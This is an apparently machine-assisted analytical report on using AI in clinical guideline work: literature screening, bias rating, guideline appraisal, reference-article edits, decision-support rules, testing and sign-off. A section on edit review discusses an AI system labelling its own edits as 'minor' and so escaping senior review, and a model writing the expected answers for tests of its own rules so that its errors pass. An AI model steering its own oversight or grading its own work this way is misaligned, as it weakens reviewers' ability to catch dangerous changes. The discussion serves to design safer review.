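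Human screeners miss studies too. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, cite a randomised trial in which single reviewers missed 13% of relevant studies, or about four in 30, which is roughly how many GPT-4o would miss in the example. Many rapid reviews rely on a single reviewer, and that reviewer's accuracy is a weak argument against using a good screening tool.

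Gartlehner and colleagues, who set out the position of a Cochrane methods group, nevertheless oppose handing any step entirely to AI. They prefer to have it recheck the abstracts that a single reviewer has excluded. If their errors were unrelated, a reviewer who misses 13% and a tool that misses 7% would together miss about 1%. The real figure is probably higher, because both will wrongly exclude studies whose abstracts don't mention the relevant patients.

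AI can also rank the records without rejecting any, while a person reads from the top until reading further seems pointless. In *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, the person had to read more than 10% of the 4,690 records and then stop after 50 irrelevant ones in a row. Such a rule can end the reading too early. If five relevant records remain among 600 unread ones, and the ranking is no better than chance at finding them, the next 50 records will all be irrelevant about 65% of the time.

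### Agreement with people and being right

All these figures measure agreement with human decisions, and the result can depend heavily on which decision researchers choose. *Efficiency and Workload Reduction of Semi-automated Citation Screening Software* describes a tool that the sepsis team tried on the same five questions before testing language models. For one question, reviewers kept 112 records after reading titles and abstracts. The software kept only 27 of them, a sensitivity of 24%. But the reviewers later rejected 104 of the 112 after reading the full papers, including most of those the software had missed. Measured against the final list of studies, the software's sensitivity was at least 75% on every question.

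The final list is a better standard, but it still consists of human judgements. Oami and colleagues report that 83% of the 18 people who manually screened studies for these questions had never published a systematic review. If those reviewers wrongly rejected a study, a model that correctly kept it would be marked as having made a false positive, while a model that also rejected it would be marked as correct.

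To measure correctness, researchers would need experts to judge the disputed records without knowing who had kept them. They would also need to check a sample of the records that people and AI both rejected, in case both were wrong.

### Rating bias and certainty

Studies that pass screening get further labels, which take more interpretation to assign. Cochrane's current tool for risk of bias in randomised trials covers five areas, including how investigators assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported only some of their results. Reviewers answer set questions about each area, and the answers lead to a label of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

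Tu and colleagues report that AI can agree closely with experts on these ratings, especially for randomised trials, but that it is not reliably consistent. They suggest using it for a first draft, with a supporting sentence and page number for each judgement. That should make verification quicker, although a quoted sentence won't show a reviewer what the trial report leaves out. They also worry about the effect on reviewers, and ask whether the result is still a systematic review if no one on the team has carefully read the included papers.

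In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4's output with manual extraction on 120 items in a review of hospital infusion pumps that exchange data with patients' electronic records. The two matched on every item about study design, 80% of those about methods, and 60% of those about the intervention, outcomes and findings. Of the 21 mismatches, 13 were misclassifications and only two were invented information. For example, the model sometimes failed to separate the effects of linking the pumps to the records from those of the wider changes around them.

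The 80% figure is close to GUIDE's 83% agreement with NICE on risk of bias, but it comes from 20 items, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. The researchers left the formal risk-of-bias ratings to people, who rated all five studies at serious risk, mainly because other changes in the hospitals could explain the results.

Part of the certainty rating needs no language model. CINeMA is software for rating confidence in network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once. People first decide how large a difference would matter to patients in either direction, which sets two boundaries. Under the imprecision rule that Tu and colleagues describe, a confidence interval that crosses one boundary raises "some concerns", and one that crosses both raises "major concerns".

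GUIDE's interval for multifocal lenses against monovision is so wide that it would cross both boundaries wherever they were sensibly set, so the rule would have given "major concerns" where GUIDE rated it "not serious". Setting the boundaries still takes judgement, but people can do it once, before they see the results, and anyone can inspect the choice.

### Rating whole guidelines

Organisations that adopt guidelines written by others need to judge the quality of those guidelines. They usually use AGREE II, in which appraisers score 23 items from 1 to 7. The items cover six domains, including rigour of development and editorial independence.

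Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, had four trained people appraise rehabilitation guidelines. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no better than chance. In the first round, the coefficient ranged from –0.09 to 0.66 across the six domains. It was lowest for clarity of presentation, which might seem easy to judge.

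A consensus meeting helped. The team then wrote a workbook that reduced the seven points to three levels of performance, with examples for each item. After that, agreement rose to between 0.84 and 0.93. Some of the gain may have come from practice and discussion, since the appraisers had already completed two rounds.

The team then gave the workbook to two AI agents, which appraised 221 of the guidelines. Average agreement with the human experts rose from 0.613 to 0.709 for the DeepSeek-R1 agent and from 0.629 to 0.687 for the o1-mini agent. Agreement between two human experts was 0.752. On six guidelines about knee surgery, the DeepSeek agent took about five and a half minutes per appraisal, while people took about eleven.

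The agents came fairly close to human agreement in half the time, and clear instructions helped people as well as AI. But a workbook can also increase agreement by leading all raters to make the same questionable choice. If its example of good stakeholder involvement is too generous, every rater who follows it will score too generously, and the agreement coefficient will still go up.

Small shifts in scoring can also change a guideline's classification. Mao and colleagues called a guideline "high quality" if it scored at least 60% in the five domains other than applicability. Raising every item from 4 to 5 moves a guideline's score from 50% to 67%, which crosses that threshold. They mention an earlier study in which GPT-4o consistently scored guidelines higher than human raters did. A model that scores this way could rank guidelines in the same order as the experts and still pass many that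 the experts would fail.

### Sorting proposed changes

After publication, a producer has to decide which topics to reopen and how closely to check each edit. Groups of people, such as the steering group that advises WHO, usually sort topics by urgency. Many developers have no timetable for updates. Of the 227 guidelines in the study by Mao and colleagues, only 78 (34.4%) included a time for updating.

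AI could screen new research as it appears and flag the topics it affects. Sensitivity would matter as much here as in the original review, because if the tool missed a new trial, the evidence on that topic would appear unchanged.

Risk is a separate scale that measures how much harm an edit could do if it were wrong, and so how senior its reviewer should be. A warning about a newly discovered drug interaction is both urgent and risky, so the pressure to hurry is greatest when a careful check is most valuable. The person proposing an edit, an editor, a fixed rule or an AI system can label its risk.

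A hypothetical publisher sends "minor" edits to one copy editor and "major" edits to a senior clinician. An AI system proposes three changes to an article on pre-eclampsia.

One type of proposed change is a spelling correction. A copy editor is enough to review a change from "asprin" to "aspirin". But if the article says "hydralzine" and the system changes it to "hydroxyzine", the correction puts the wrong drug in the article. The author meant hydralazine, which doctors use to lower dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy, while hydroxyzine is an antihistamine.

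Another edit changes "75 mg" to "75 mcg". The added letter cuts the dose of aspirin a thousandfold, which would leave women with no useful treatment. The opposite error could kill someone if it involved a drug that doctors give in micrograms. A change from "0.075 g" to "75 mg" also alters the unit but leaves the dose unchanged. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and so is its type unless someone does the arithmetic.

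The last edit tidies the wording of a contraindication, a reason not to give a drug. The old sentence was an instruction to clinicians not to give aspirin to women with a bleeding disorder or an active stomach ulcer. In the new one, aspirin is unsuitable for women with a bleeding disorder and an active stomach ulcer. Most doctors would probably understand what was meant, but if a programmer turns the new sentence into a decision-support rule, the software may warn only about women who have both conditions. The edit changes no number, unit or drug name, and the new sentence reads well.

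### When the system that writes the edit also labels it

If the AI system decides which of its own edits are "minor", it partly decides how people will review them. Its labels can be wrong even if it isn't trying to avoid scrutiny. A system that replaces "or" with "and" because it treats the two sentences as equivalent will, for the same reason, label the change as stylistic. The labels are therefore least reliable for edits where the system has misunderstood something, which are the edits that most need a senior reader.

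Human editors can also label an important change as trivial because they believe it is, but an AI system can propose thousands of edits and repeat the same error across all of them.

A publisher can avoid much of the problem by using ordinary software, rather than the AI system, to label edits. The software can compare the old and new text and mark an edit "major" if it changes a number, a unit, a drug name or anything in the section on contraindications. These rules would catch all three dangerous edits above. Because they are so sensitive, they would also send the correction of "asprin" and the harmless conversion from grams to a senior clinician. They would miss some changes of meaning elsewhere, such as an edit from "probably reduces" to "reduces" in the evidence summary, unless someone had thought to list such words.

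A separate AI classifier could catch some of what the rules miss, because it can compare the meaning of the two versions. The publisher would have to measure its sensitivity on edits whose risk experts had already judged. If 30 edits in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier with 95% sensitivity would still send one or two of them to the easier review route. A classifier built on the same model that wrote the edits might do worse, since it could misread the same sentences.

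Randomly checking edits labelled "minor" would show how often that label is wrong, but it takes a lot of reading. If one in 100 of these labels is wrong, a clinician who reads 50 of the edits has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. She would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The strongest arrangement is probably for the rules to set the lowest permitted level of review, and for the drafting system and the classifier to be able to raise that level but never lower it. The drafting system's assessment of its own edit can then trigger extra review when it signals doubt, but an overconfident assessment can't reduce the review the rules require. The publisher would also have to treat any change to the rules as "major", because otherwise an edit to the list of protected words could move a whole class of changes to the copy editor unnoticed.

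## Writing and testing knowledge bases and decision-support rules

Reference publishers and hospitals revise their content year-round, so they find evidence, edit and approve changes far more often than a guideline panel does. Some of this content also has to run as software, which can't use common sense to make up for a badly worded sentence.

### How publishers maintain reference articles

Publishers describe in their editorial policies what staff are meant to do in this work, but these company claims are not evidence of how reliably staff do it.

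Expert clinicians write the articles in UpToDate, a reference work owned by Wolters Kluwer. According to its *Editorial policy*, the author, a staff physician and a section editor review every new article and every revision, and a separate team checks that recommendations are clear and consistent with the evidence. According to the *Editorial process* of DynaMed, a competing reference work, at least one editor who took no part in drafting a recommendation verifies it, and all the editors must agree on its wording and strength before publication. BMJ Best Practice says its pharmacists read regulators' drug alerts every day and approve every dose, and that pharmacists and senior editors sign off all updates. It gives priority to drug changes that could affect patient safety.

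All three publishers claim that someone other than the author reads each change. None of their policies includes the number of errors these readers catch, so there is no published baseline to compare an AI reviewer with.

UpToDate also forbids its authors, editors and peer reviewers to use generative AI to create or maintain content. It last reviewed that policy in March 2024, but Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*, which describes the company's newer AI product, still calls the editorial process "unchanged". BMJ, by contrast, uses AI to help update its exam questions for doctors, and experts verify each one, according to BMJ OnExamination's *How we are using AI*. Exam questions are a safer place to start using AI because a wrong one misleads someone preparing for an exam rather than a doctor choosing a treatment.

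### Finding evidence and answering questions

AI has been used longest in surveillance, the routine search for new studies. McMaster University in Canada searches about 125 journals every night, and a machine-learning classifier picks out articles that meet the university's standards for rigour and relevance. Staff then appraise the selected articles by hand. According to *The McMaster Health Information Research Unit*, the classifier keeps 99% of qualifying articles and cuts manual appraisal by 60%. DynaMed uses McMaster's database, and says it also monitors the websites of guideline organisations automatically. *A Machine Learning–Powered Literature Surveillance Approach to Identify High-Quality Studies From PubMed*, by Kavanagh, Navarro-Ruan and colleagues, describes a similar process for diseases on which the usual journals publish little.

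Language models can also propose the edit. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a test on a German-language society guideline for a type of lymphoma. In August 2025, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high the 2021 version of the guideline and had them search the web and propose updates. The human revision had been under way since February 2024, but its drafts were confidential until publication in October 2025, so the models could not have seen it in training or online. The official revision served as the answer key, though it reflects only one committee's judgement.

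AI tools such as UpToDate Expert AI and DynaMed's Dyna AI also answer clinicians' questions directly. They find relevant passages in the approved articles and use a language model to write an answer from those passages. Dyna AI shows its sources beside the answer, according to CHAI's registry entry for the product, *Dyna AI*.

UpToDate's ban therefore seems odd, because it covers articles that several physicians read before publication but not the answers that software composes from them, which no editor reads before the clinician does. A publisher can't approve these answers one by one, so it has to approve the articles and test the software.

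### Suggested changes to alerts and order sets

Hospitals maintain their own alerts and order sets, and an outdated item can affect many patients. *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians* reports that doctors in one multihospital system used standard order sets 335,066 times in 2021.

An early experiment, *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), had five clinicians rate 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from people for improving seven alerts. ChatGPT produced nine of the 20 highest-scoring suggestions. If the two sources had been equally good, it would have produced about 11, because it supplied more than half of all the suggestions.

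Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*, tried a newer design on a larger scale, using several language-model agents to produce 735 suggestions for 71 order sets. Three physicians rated 96 of the suggestions, covering nine order sets. They rated 54% highly accurate, 19% highly useful and 16% feasible, and thought 12% would have a direct impact.

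The median order set received two useful suggestions out of about ten. Reading ten short suggestions may well be quicker than finding two improvements from scratch, so the system could save time. But nearly half the suggestions were not rated highly for accuracy, so a hospital could not safely apply them without review. Reviewers would also have to spend time on many suggestions that were accurate but not worth making.

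### Turning a recommendation into a rule

Before software can use a recommendation, someone has to write it as logic. A common format is Clinical Quality Language, which people can read and software can run. The rule uses data from the patient's electronic record, and the record system triggers it at set moments, such as when a doctor places an order. Writing the rules is slow. *PathWISE* (2026) mentions a project in which clinical experts had to co-author 296 of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) attributes much of the work to ambiguous exclusions, which experts have to translate into strict logic and standard codes.

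*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a recommendation on suspected pancreatic cancer as an example. NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have weight loss and at least one of diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation or new-onset diabetes.

A doctor can follow that sentence without help, but a programmer has to make several more decisions. Age is easy to calculate from a date of birth, but weight loss is harder to identify because the record may hold it as a code, as two weights measured months apart, or as a phrase in a letter. The sentence also gives no threshold for weight loss and no time limit for "new-onset" diabetes. It lists no exceptions, though a hospital would probably want to suppress the reminder for someone who had the scan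 last week.

Suppose a hospital decides that diabetes is new if a doctor diagnosed it in the past year, and that a scan in the past month cancels the reminder. The rule might then be:

- If the patient is at least 60, has weight loss and at least one of the seven other findings, and has had no abdominal CT scan in the past month, suggest considering an urgent CT scan.
- If the record doesn't show whether the patient has lost weight, but all the other conditions hold, ask the clinician to check.

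The hospital's two time limits and the whole second line are not in NICE's sentence. A reviewer who checks the rule only against the guideline will find no source for these additions, so they need clinical review as well as verification.

### Five test patients

These hypothetical patients would make a reasonable start on testing the rule, and none of them has had a recent scan:

| Patient | Correct result |
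|---|---|
| Aged 67, weight loss and back pain | Suggest a scan |
| Aged exactly 60, weight loss and constipation | Suggest a scan |
| Aged 59, weight loss and back pain | No suggestion |
| Aged 72, back pain, no weight recorded for two years | Ask about weight loss |
| Aged 64, weight loss, diabetes since 2009, no other findings | No suggestion |

Suppose the programmer writes the first line as "age at least 60 and weight loss and diarrhoea or back pain or abdominal pain", and so on through the list. This reads much like NICE's sentence, and a reviewer comparing the two would probably pass it. But most programming languages group "and" before "or", so the software would apply the age and weight-loss conditions only to people with diarrhoea. Anyone with back pain would trigger the reminder, including a 25-year-old who had strained a muscle.

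The software wrongly suggests a scan for the 59-year-old, which exposes the mistake, but only because she has back pain. If the tester had chosen diarrhoea instead, the faulty rule would have produced the correct result and passed all three age tests. Each threshold is therefore worth testing with more than one combination of findings.

The case of the 72-year-old tests what happens when a fact is missing. The software that Gupta and colleagues used treats any fact absent from the record as false, so it would behave as if she had not lost weight. Her doctor would see no reminder, just as if her record showed a steady weight.

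Missing data can also trigger advice. NICE recommends a specialised CT scan for people who have pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. If nobody has recorded whether a patient is jaundiced, the software treats the patient as not jaundiced and offers the scan. Gupta and colleagues accept that a system in real use would have to distinguish absent, unknown and explicitly ruled-out conditions, and that clinicians would have to oversee it.

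### Rules written by language models

Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert NICE's guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into rules. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then listed the relationships between them (such as "has a symptom" or "offer a scan"), and finally wrote the rules using only those terms and relationships. The researchers gave it six worked examples at each step.

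The model produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians independently compared each rule with NICE's wording, with the help of a plain-English version. They found few invented details, and only one on the pancreatic guideline, where the model replaced an ordinary CT scan with a specialised kind that nearby text mentioned often.

The more common error was leaving something out, such as the word "urgent". The reviewers classed such rules as "incomplete translation but still clinically effective". That seems too lenient when "urgent" is missing from a cancer guideline, because a patient who gets a routine scan may wait much longer for a diagnosis.

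According to the abstract, the model translated most recommendations correctly, but its average accuracy for lung cancer was only 54.8%. A simpler method, in which the model wrote the rules in a single step, scored 58.2%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. All the worked examples came from the pancreatic guideline, so lung cancer is the better test of how the method would perform on new material. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the lung guideline's more varied wording made the examples less useful.

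The team then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by cancer specialists. On average, 89% of the recommendations the system made for a patient were correct, but it made only 77% of those it should have made. These averages don't show that the system omitted one recommendation for at least seven of the 20 patients. Most of the errors arose when the model turned the patient descriptions into facts for the rules to use, so even a perfect reviewer could not have found them by reading the rules. The 20 patients also triggered only about 64% of the rules. If that figure applies to the 40 rules, about 14 of them never ran.

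In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of writing rules for sorting COVID-19 patients by risk without a guideline to convert. Two hospitals already used a set of 41 rules that senior clinicians had written. The researchers ran the models' rules and the clinicians' rules on data from 109 patients, whose repeated readings had produced 3,277 risk levels, and measured how often the results matched.

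In 14 of 20 early attempts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the rules relied on information the hospitals' system did not hold, and the other six matched the clinicians' rules at most 26.4% of the time. Naming the available variables in the prompt improved the results, as did using newer models that reason before they answer. Grok-4 did best, with an average match of 81.7% when the researchers led it through the task in stages.

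The results behind that average also varied widely. The researchers repeated each prompt ten times, and with one prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's rules matched the clinicians' anywhere from 2.3% to 85.3% of the time. A hospital that tried the prompt once could have badly misjudged the model. Many of the generated rule sets also failed to mark patients with missing data as "uncertain". Sivasothy and colleagues suggest defining "uncertain" in the prompt, which would probably help, but a person had to notice the gap first.

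Accuracy here means agreement with the clinicians' rules, which can overstate how good a model's rules are. Across all prompts, Grok-4's median rule set had only six rules. A set that small could agree with the clinicians' rules on everyday readings but lack the rules for rare emergencies.

Newer models will probably write better rules than these. Variation between runs is also less of a problem when a model writes a rule once, because people can test the version they keep. When a model instead rereads the guideline for each patient, no one can test every answer in advance. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares these two approaches on the same inputs to work out which parts of the job suit a model and which suit fixed rules.

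### Who decides the expected answers

If the model that wrote a rule also writes the expected answers for its tests, the tests can miss the model's mistakes. Suppose the model takes "new-onset diabetes" to mean any diabetes and writes the rule that way. When it writes the test for the 64-year-old diagnosed in 2009, it gives "suggest a scan" as the correct result. The software suggests a scan, so the test passes even though the rule and the expected answer are both wrong.

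Tests written by the same model are still useful for catching slips in the code, but they can't reliably catch a misunderstanding of the guideline. A model that left out the brackets around the seven findings would probably still write a test that treats a 59-year-old as outside the recommendation, and that test would fail and expose the mistake.

Some automated checks have the same limit. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a language model extracts recommendations from guidelines, and the system turns each one into a decision tree and then into a short program. It then checks that the program runs and gives results consistent with the tree. This is a sensible check on the programming, but if the tree contains a misreading of the guideline, a program that matches the tree will reproduce it, and only comparing the tree with the guideline could reveal the error.

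The expected answers could instead come from clinicians, from the source text or from a second model. Clinicians are the most independent, and they can answer questions the guideline leaves open, such as what to do about the 72-year-old's missing weight. But they cost the most, and they may say what they would do rather than what the guideline says. For example, many doctors might want to scan a 59-year-old with weight loss and back pain. That answer would be wrong in a test of whether the rule matches NICE's advice, although it might be a good reason to review the age limit. Clinicians also disagree with each other. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, agreement between reviewers on the staged method's rules was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, even though they had NICE's wording in front of them.

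Answers taken from the source text are easy to verify, because the tester can write the relevant phrase beside each one. For example, "aged 60 and over" settles the answer for the 60-year-old. But the text can't settle what it doesn't mention, and someone still has to interpret it. One compromise is to use a text for provisional answers only. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* used a published protocol for telephone nurses to give each test case a provisional level of urgency, and established the final answers in a later step.

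A second model can write hundreds of test cases for little money. In *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, researchers had three models each write 30 short descriptions of cancer patients, including ten who were eligible for a trial and ten who were not. They had built an earlier version of their tool with cases from ChatGPT, which was not one of the three. Using different models for the final test makes a tool less likely to do well merely because it suits one model's style. The expected answers are still correct only if the models wrote the kinds of patients they were asked for, so someone has to check that the "eligible" patients really are eligible.

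A second model gives less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each model misreads 50 recommendations in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only two or three. But if half of the first model's 50 errors come from ambiguous sentences that mislead both models in the same way, 25 wrong rules will pass.

A hospital could combine the three sources. Clinicians would set the answers for thresholds, exceptions and missing data before they saw the rule, and cite the source text wherever it gave the answer. A second model would suggest more test patients, and people would review any case where its answer differed from the rule's. This would take clinicians far less time than writing every test.

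### Testing the tool as well as the content

A hospital needs to test each rule to see whether it gives the right advice, and test the tool that writes the rules to see how often it writes them correctly. A tool that writes 95% of its rules correctly still produces 50 wrong ones in every 1,000, and one rule passing its tests is little evidence that the next rule is correct.

NICE has written an internal guide for testing tools, mainly those built on language models. Sonabend-Friend, Merchant and colleagues describe it in *Governance and Safeguards to Evaluate Generative AI Tools at NICE*, an abstract for a health economics conference in November 2026. A tool starts with a proof of concept, which shows whether the idea works. It then moves through set phases to shadow testing, in which developers compare it with NICE's real workflows. In a shadow test, staff usually carry on as normal and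 the tool's output doesn't affect the guidance, so developers can try the tool on difficult real cases without its mistakes doing harm.

Developers must evaluate a tool on separate data from the data they used to build it. Otherwise, they could adjust a prompt until it gave the right answers for 20 test patients and learn little about how it would perform for other patients. They must also choose their measures of success in advance, because a team could report the pancreatic results for the same 20 patients as 89% or 77%, depending on whether it counted wrong suggestions or missed ones.

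The tests run on computers separate from NICE's working systems, and analysts can change only preset settings. After an outside partner reviewed the guide, NICE added more on accountability and responsibility, along with advice to consider holding back a further set of data for testing prompts. This advice is good because developers who evaluate many versions of a prompt on the same data will gradually fit the prompt to that data.

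Sonabend-Friend and colleagues give no performance figures, so the guide is evidence that the procedure is sound, but does not show that the tool works well. Its first tests concern committee discussion and the interpretation of evidence, which require much more judgement than screening or copying data. Success in these tests may be hard to define in advance, since two committees could reasonably interpret the same evidence differently.

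Automatic scoring also has limits. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tried to score AI advice by comparing its wording with doctors' notes. This failed because the notes were very short and full of local abbreviations, so good advice could look nothing like them. Instead, three clinicians rated six models' answers to ten cases.

UpToDate Expert AI depends especially heavily on tool testing because no editor sees its answers in advance. *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, a Wolters Kluwer paper by Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues, describes how the company tests it. Physician editors write criteria for what a good answer to each question should contain. The company says that in the latest test, with 1,669 questions and more than 15,000 criteria, the tool gave "clinically aligned information" for 99.9% of the criteria.

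That figure excludes omissions, which the company counts separately. It says two general-purpose models left out more than its own tool did, but doesn't give the tool's rate. The editors who wrote the criteria also work for UpToDate, so a tool that draws on UpToDate's articles has an advantage over models that don't.

Another test checked for statements that did not come from UpToDate's articles and flagged 608 of 15,681 claims (3.9%), or more than one for every two answers. Many may be false alarms, since the company puts the test's background error at 1% to 4%, and some of the outside information was correct. The test also can't show whether the articles themselves are right.

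Bond (2026), writing on behalf of the same company in *Grounding Clinical AI in Evidence*, argues that a good tool should sometimes decline to answer. UpToDate Expert AI is meant to do this when it finds no relevant article, but Dardas and colleagues don't report how often it succeeds. They report more than 1,000 deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, and they concluded that experts judge harm better than automatic scoring does. The company is now developing an audit in which its authors and section editors will look for harmful errors in answers to users' questions. If they review answers the tool has already given, the audit can improve later answers but can't protect clinicians who have already read the harmful ones.

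## Who approves clinical guidance and what a signature means

Tests can measure how often a tool is right, but a person or committee still has to decide whether a particular guideline, article or rule goes out to clinicians. They usually record that decision with a signature, which may be only a click in a document system. Some signatures don't prove that anyone judged the content, though people may treat them as proof because they are easy to see and count.

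### What approval requires

Suppose the chair of a hospital committee has to approve the rule that suggests a CT scan for possible pancreatic cancer. She needs authority from the hospital to release the rule. A cancer specialist might understand the rule better than she does and still have no right to switch it on. She also needs access to the evidence (NICE's wording, the rule's logic and its test results) and enough time to read it. If she refuses, the rule has to stay off. The hospital has to record what she approved, including the version. She also has to answer for the result, so if the rule fails to prompt scans that patients needed, her employer, her professional regulator or a court can ask why she released it.

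A signature can lack some of these. The chair might sign forty rules at the end of a long meeting after seeing only a one-line summary of each. She has the authority and will have to answer for any harm, but she never saw the evidence. Or the hospital might ask a junior pharmacist to sign a form the day before installation. He has read every line of the logic but can't stop the installation, so his signature shows only that he knew about the rule. WHO's outside experts on aspirin were in a similar position because they could not change a recommendation. And if a whole committee signs through one shared account, it may be hard to find anyone who will answer for the decision.

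Differences between versions cause more trouble in software than in print. A committee might approve the pancreatic rule in plain English, and a programmer might then leave out the brackets when coding it, which changes who gets a reminder. Nobody has approved the logic the software is running, even though the committee did sign the English version.

An AI system can easily produce the record by writing "approved" beside a date. People disagree about whether it could ever meet the other conditions.

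### How NICE approves a guideline

The directors and senior staff who approve NICE's recommendations for its Board form the guidance executive. According to NICE, the quality-assurance report they rely on must cover whether the recommendations:

- address all the issues in the guideline's scope
- are consistent with the evidence
- came from the agreed processes and methods
- show due regard for the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality and foster good relations
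- will affect resources when the health service puts them into practice.

Most of this concerns process and coverage, and the guidance executive works from the staff's conclusion even when judging consistency with the evidence. A guideline on aspirin that left out the risk of bleeding might pass on every point, because the topic would be in scope, the recommendation would agree with the trials and the developers would have followed the methods.

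The guidance executive can question the developers and refer a matter of particular significance to the executive team or the Board. NICE's procedure has no separate step for rejecting a guideline outright, but the guidance executive's approval is necessary and can presumably be withheld. Even without a refusal, a question that the developers can't answer would probably delay publication.

Designated staff also check and sign off the assessment of equality and health inequalities, which the development team and the guideline committee keep up to date, before NICE publishes it with the guideline. Stakeholders who receive the final text in advance have to report any substantive error at least a week before publication. That leaves NICE about a week, which is enough to correct a wrong number but probably not to revise a recommendation that needs to go back to the committee.

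The guidance executive's members don't reread the trials, but that alone doesn't make their approval a formality. They would do it worse than the specialists who have already done it, and it would take months. This division of work is sensible as long as somebody earlier in the process has read the evidence.

### WHO's Guidelines Review Committee

WHO also has a central body that approves guidelines from many departments. According to WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee*, the committee's purpose is to develop and implement procedures that ensure guidelines are based on the best available evidence and produced in line with internationally accepted practice. This duty concerns method, probably because no committee of ordinary size could include experts on all the subjects involved. The guidelines it has approved cover malaria, abortion care, infertility, HIV services, infections from catheters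 and the food that schools serve.

It has also approved a "digital adaptation kit" on measuring blood pressure at home during pregnancy, which sets out what a digital system needs in order to apply WHO's recommendations. Its work therefore extends partway to decision-support rules, where a small ambiguity can do more harm than in a printed guideline.

WHO's handbook for guideline developers gives a fair idea of what good method involves. It covers searching for and rating evidence, managing experts' conflicts of interest, choosing a balanced panel, reaching consensus and reporting the result. An approver can check most of these from documents. Even if she knows nothing about pre-eclampsia, she can see that the panel declared its interests and that reviewers used GRADE to rate the evidence.

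Such a check can miss errors like the apparent one in the bleeding figures of WHO's aspirin guideline. An approver who asked whether anyone had double-checked the tables would truthfully have been told yes, and the wrong number would still have been published.

### Signing for what a machine has read

At both organisations, the last people to approve a guideline rely on earlier reviewers for the clinical detail. If an AI system takes over some of the earlier reviewers' reading, the final signatures will look the same even though people will have done less of the reading.

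Suppose a guideline body adopts a workflow like GUIDE's as its agreed method, and its approvers keep working exactly as before. People may then never see a study that both models reject, but the quality-assurance report can still truthfully confirm that developers followed the agreed method. It can also confirm that the recommendations are consistent with the evidence in the tables, even if the models left numbers out of the tables, as GUIDE's models did.

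A body could reduce the problem by adding a few lines to the report on which records and numbers people had read, which ones only an AI system had read, and how many errors people found when they checked a sample. The approvers could then refuse a guideline because people had read too little of the evidence behind it.

### From author to alert in a hospital

Hospitals organise approval in different ways, but a new decision-support rule usually involves several groups. For the pancreatic rule, a doctor or pharmacist drafts it from NICE's recommendation. Cancer specialists review the clinical content, including the hospital's own additions, such as counting diabetes as new for one year. A committee then decides whether to install it. This is often the pharmacy committee for rules about drugs, and may be a decision-support committee for other rules. The committee has to consider the rule alongside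 all the alerts doctors already see, because even a correct reminder can do harm if it leads them to close reminders unread. Technical staff build and install the rule, and someone monitors it afterwards.

The specialists can judge whether one year is a sensible limit, but few of them can read the code, and the programmer may not know how NICE meant the sentence to be read. An error in the brackets could therefore get past both. The hospital can reduce this risk by having the committee approve a set of test patients along with the rule. A committee that can't read code can still see that a 59-year-old with back pain should not trigger the reminder, and it can require the programmer to show that she doesn't.

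Installation can introduce new errors. For example, the live system might store weight under a code that the test system didn't use, so the rule finds no weight for anyone. Someone who counted the reminders each week and knew roughly how many to expect would notice this fairly quickly. The counts also need to reach the people who approved the rule. Otherwise they can no longer judge it, and they will first hear of a problem when a patient has come to harm.

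### The clinical safety officer

In England, two NHS standards add a named clinical safety officer to this process, who is a clinician trained in risk management. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care organisations that use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both published in 2018. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents, and have a clinical safety officer throughout development. Care organisations have these officers too, and NHS England says thousands have been trained so far.

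A hospital that wants to use a product must assess the risks of its planned use and make sure that the developer complies with DCB0129. The NHS advises against adopting technology that does not meet the standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 consultation questions* lists clinical decision support among the systems that the two standards cover.

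The required documents indicate what the officer's signature should rest on. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets requirements for suppliers, lists a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. The safety case report presents the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough to use. The hazard log must record each hazard's discovery, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, with version numbers or dates so that a reader can trace every change.

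For the pancreatic rule, one entry might be that the reminder does not appear when the record contains no recent weight. The entry would describe the possible harm (a late cancer diagnosis), its likelihood, the remedy (the extra line asking the clinician to check), and the test that shows the remedy works. This is far more useful than a bare signature, because a later reader can see what the officer knew and disagree with a particular judgement. However, the safety case assesses the software and its use. An officer who signs it has not re-examined whether 60 is the right age for offering a scan, and has to rely on NICE for that.

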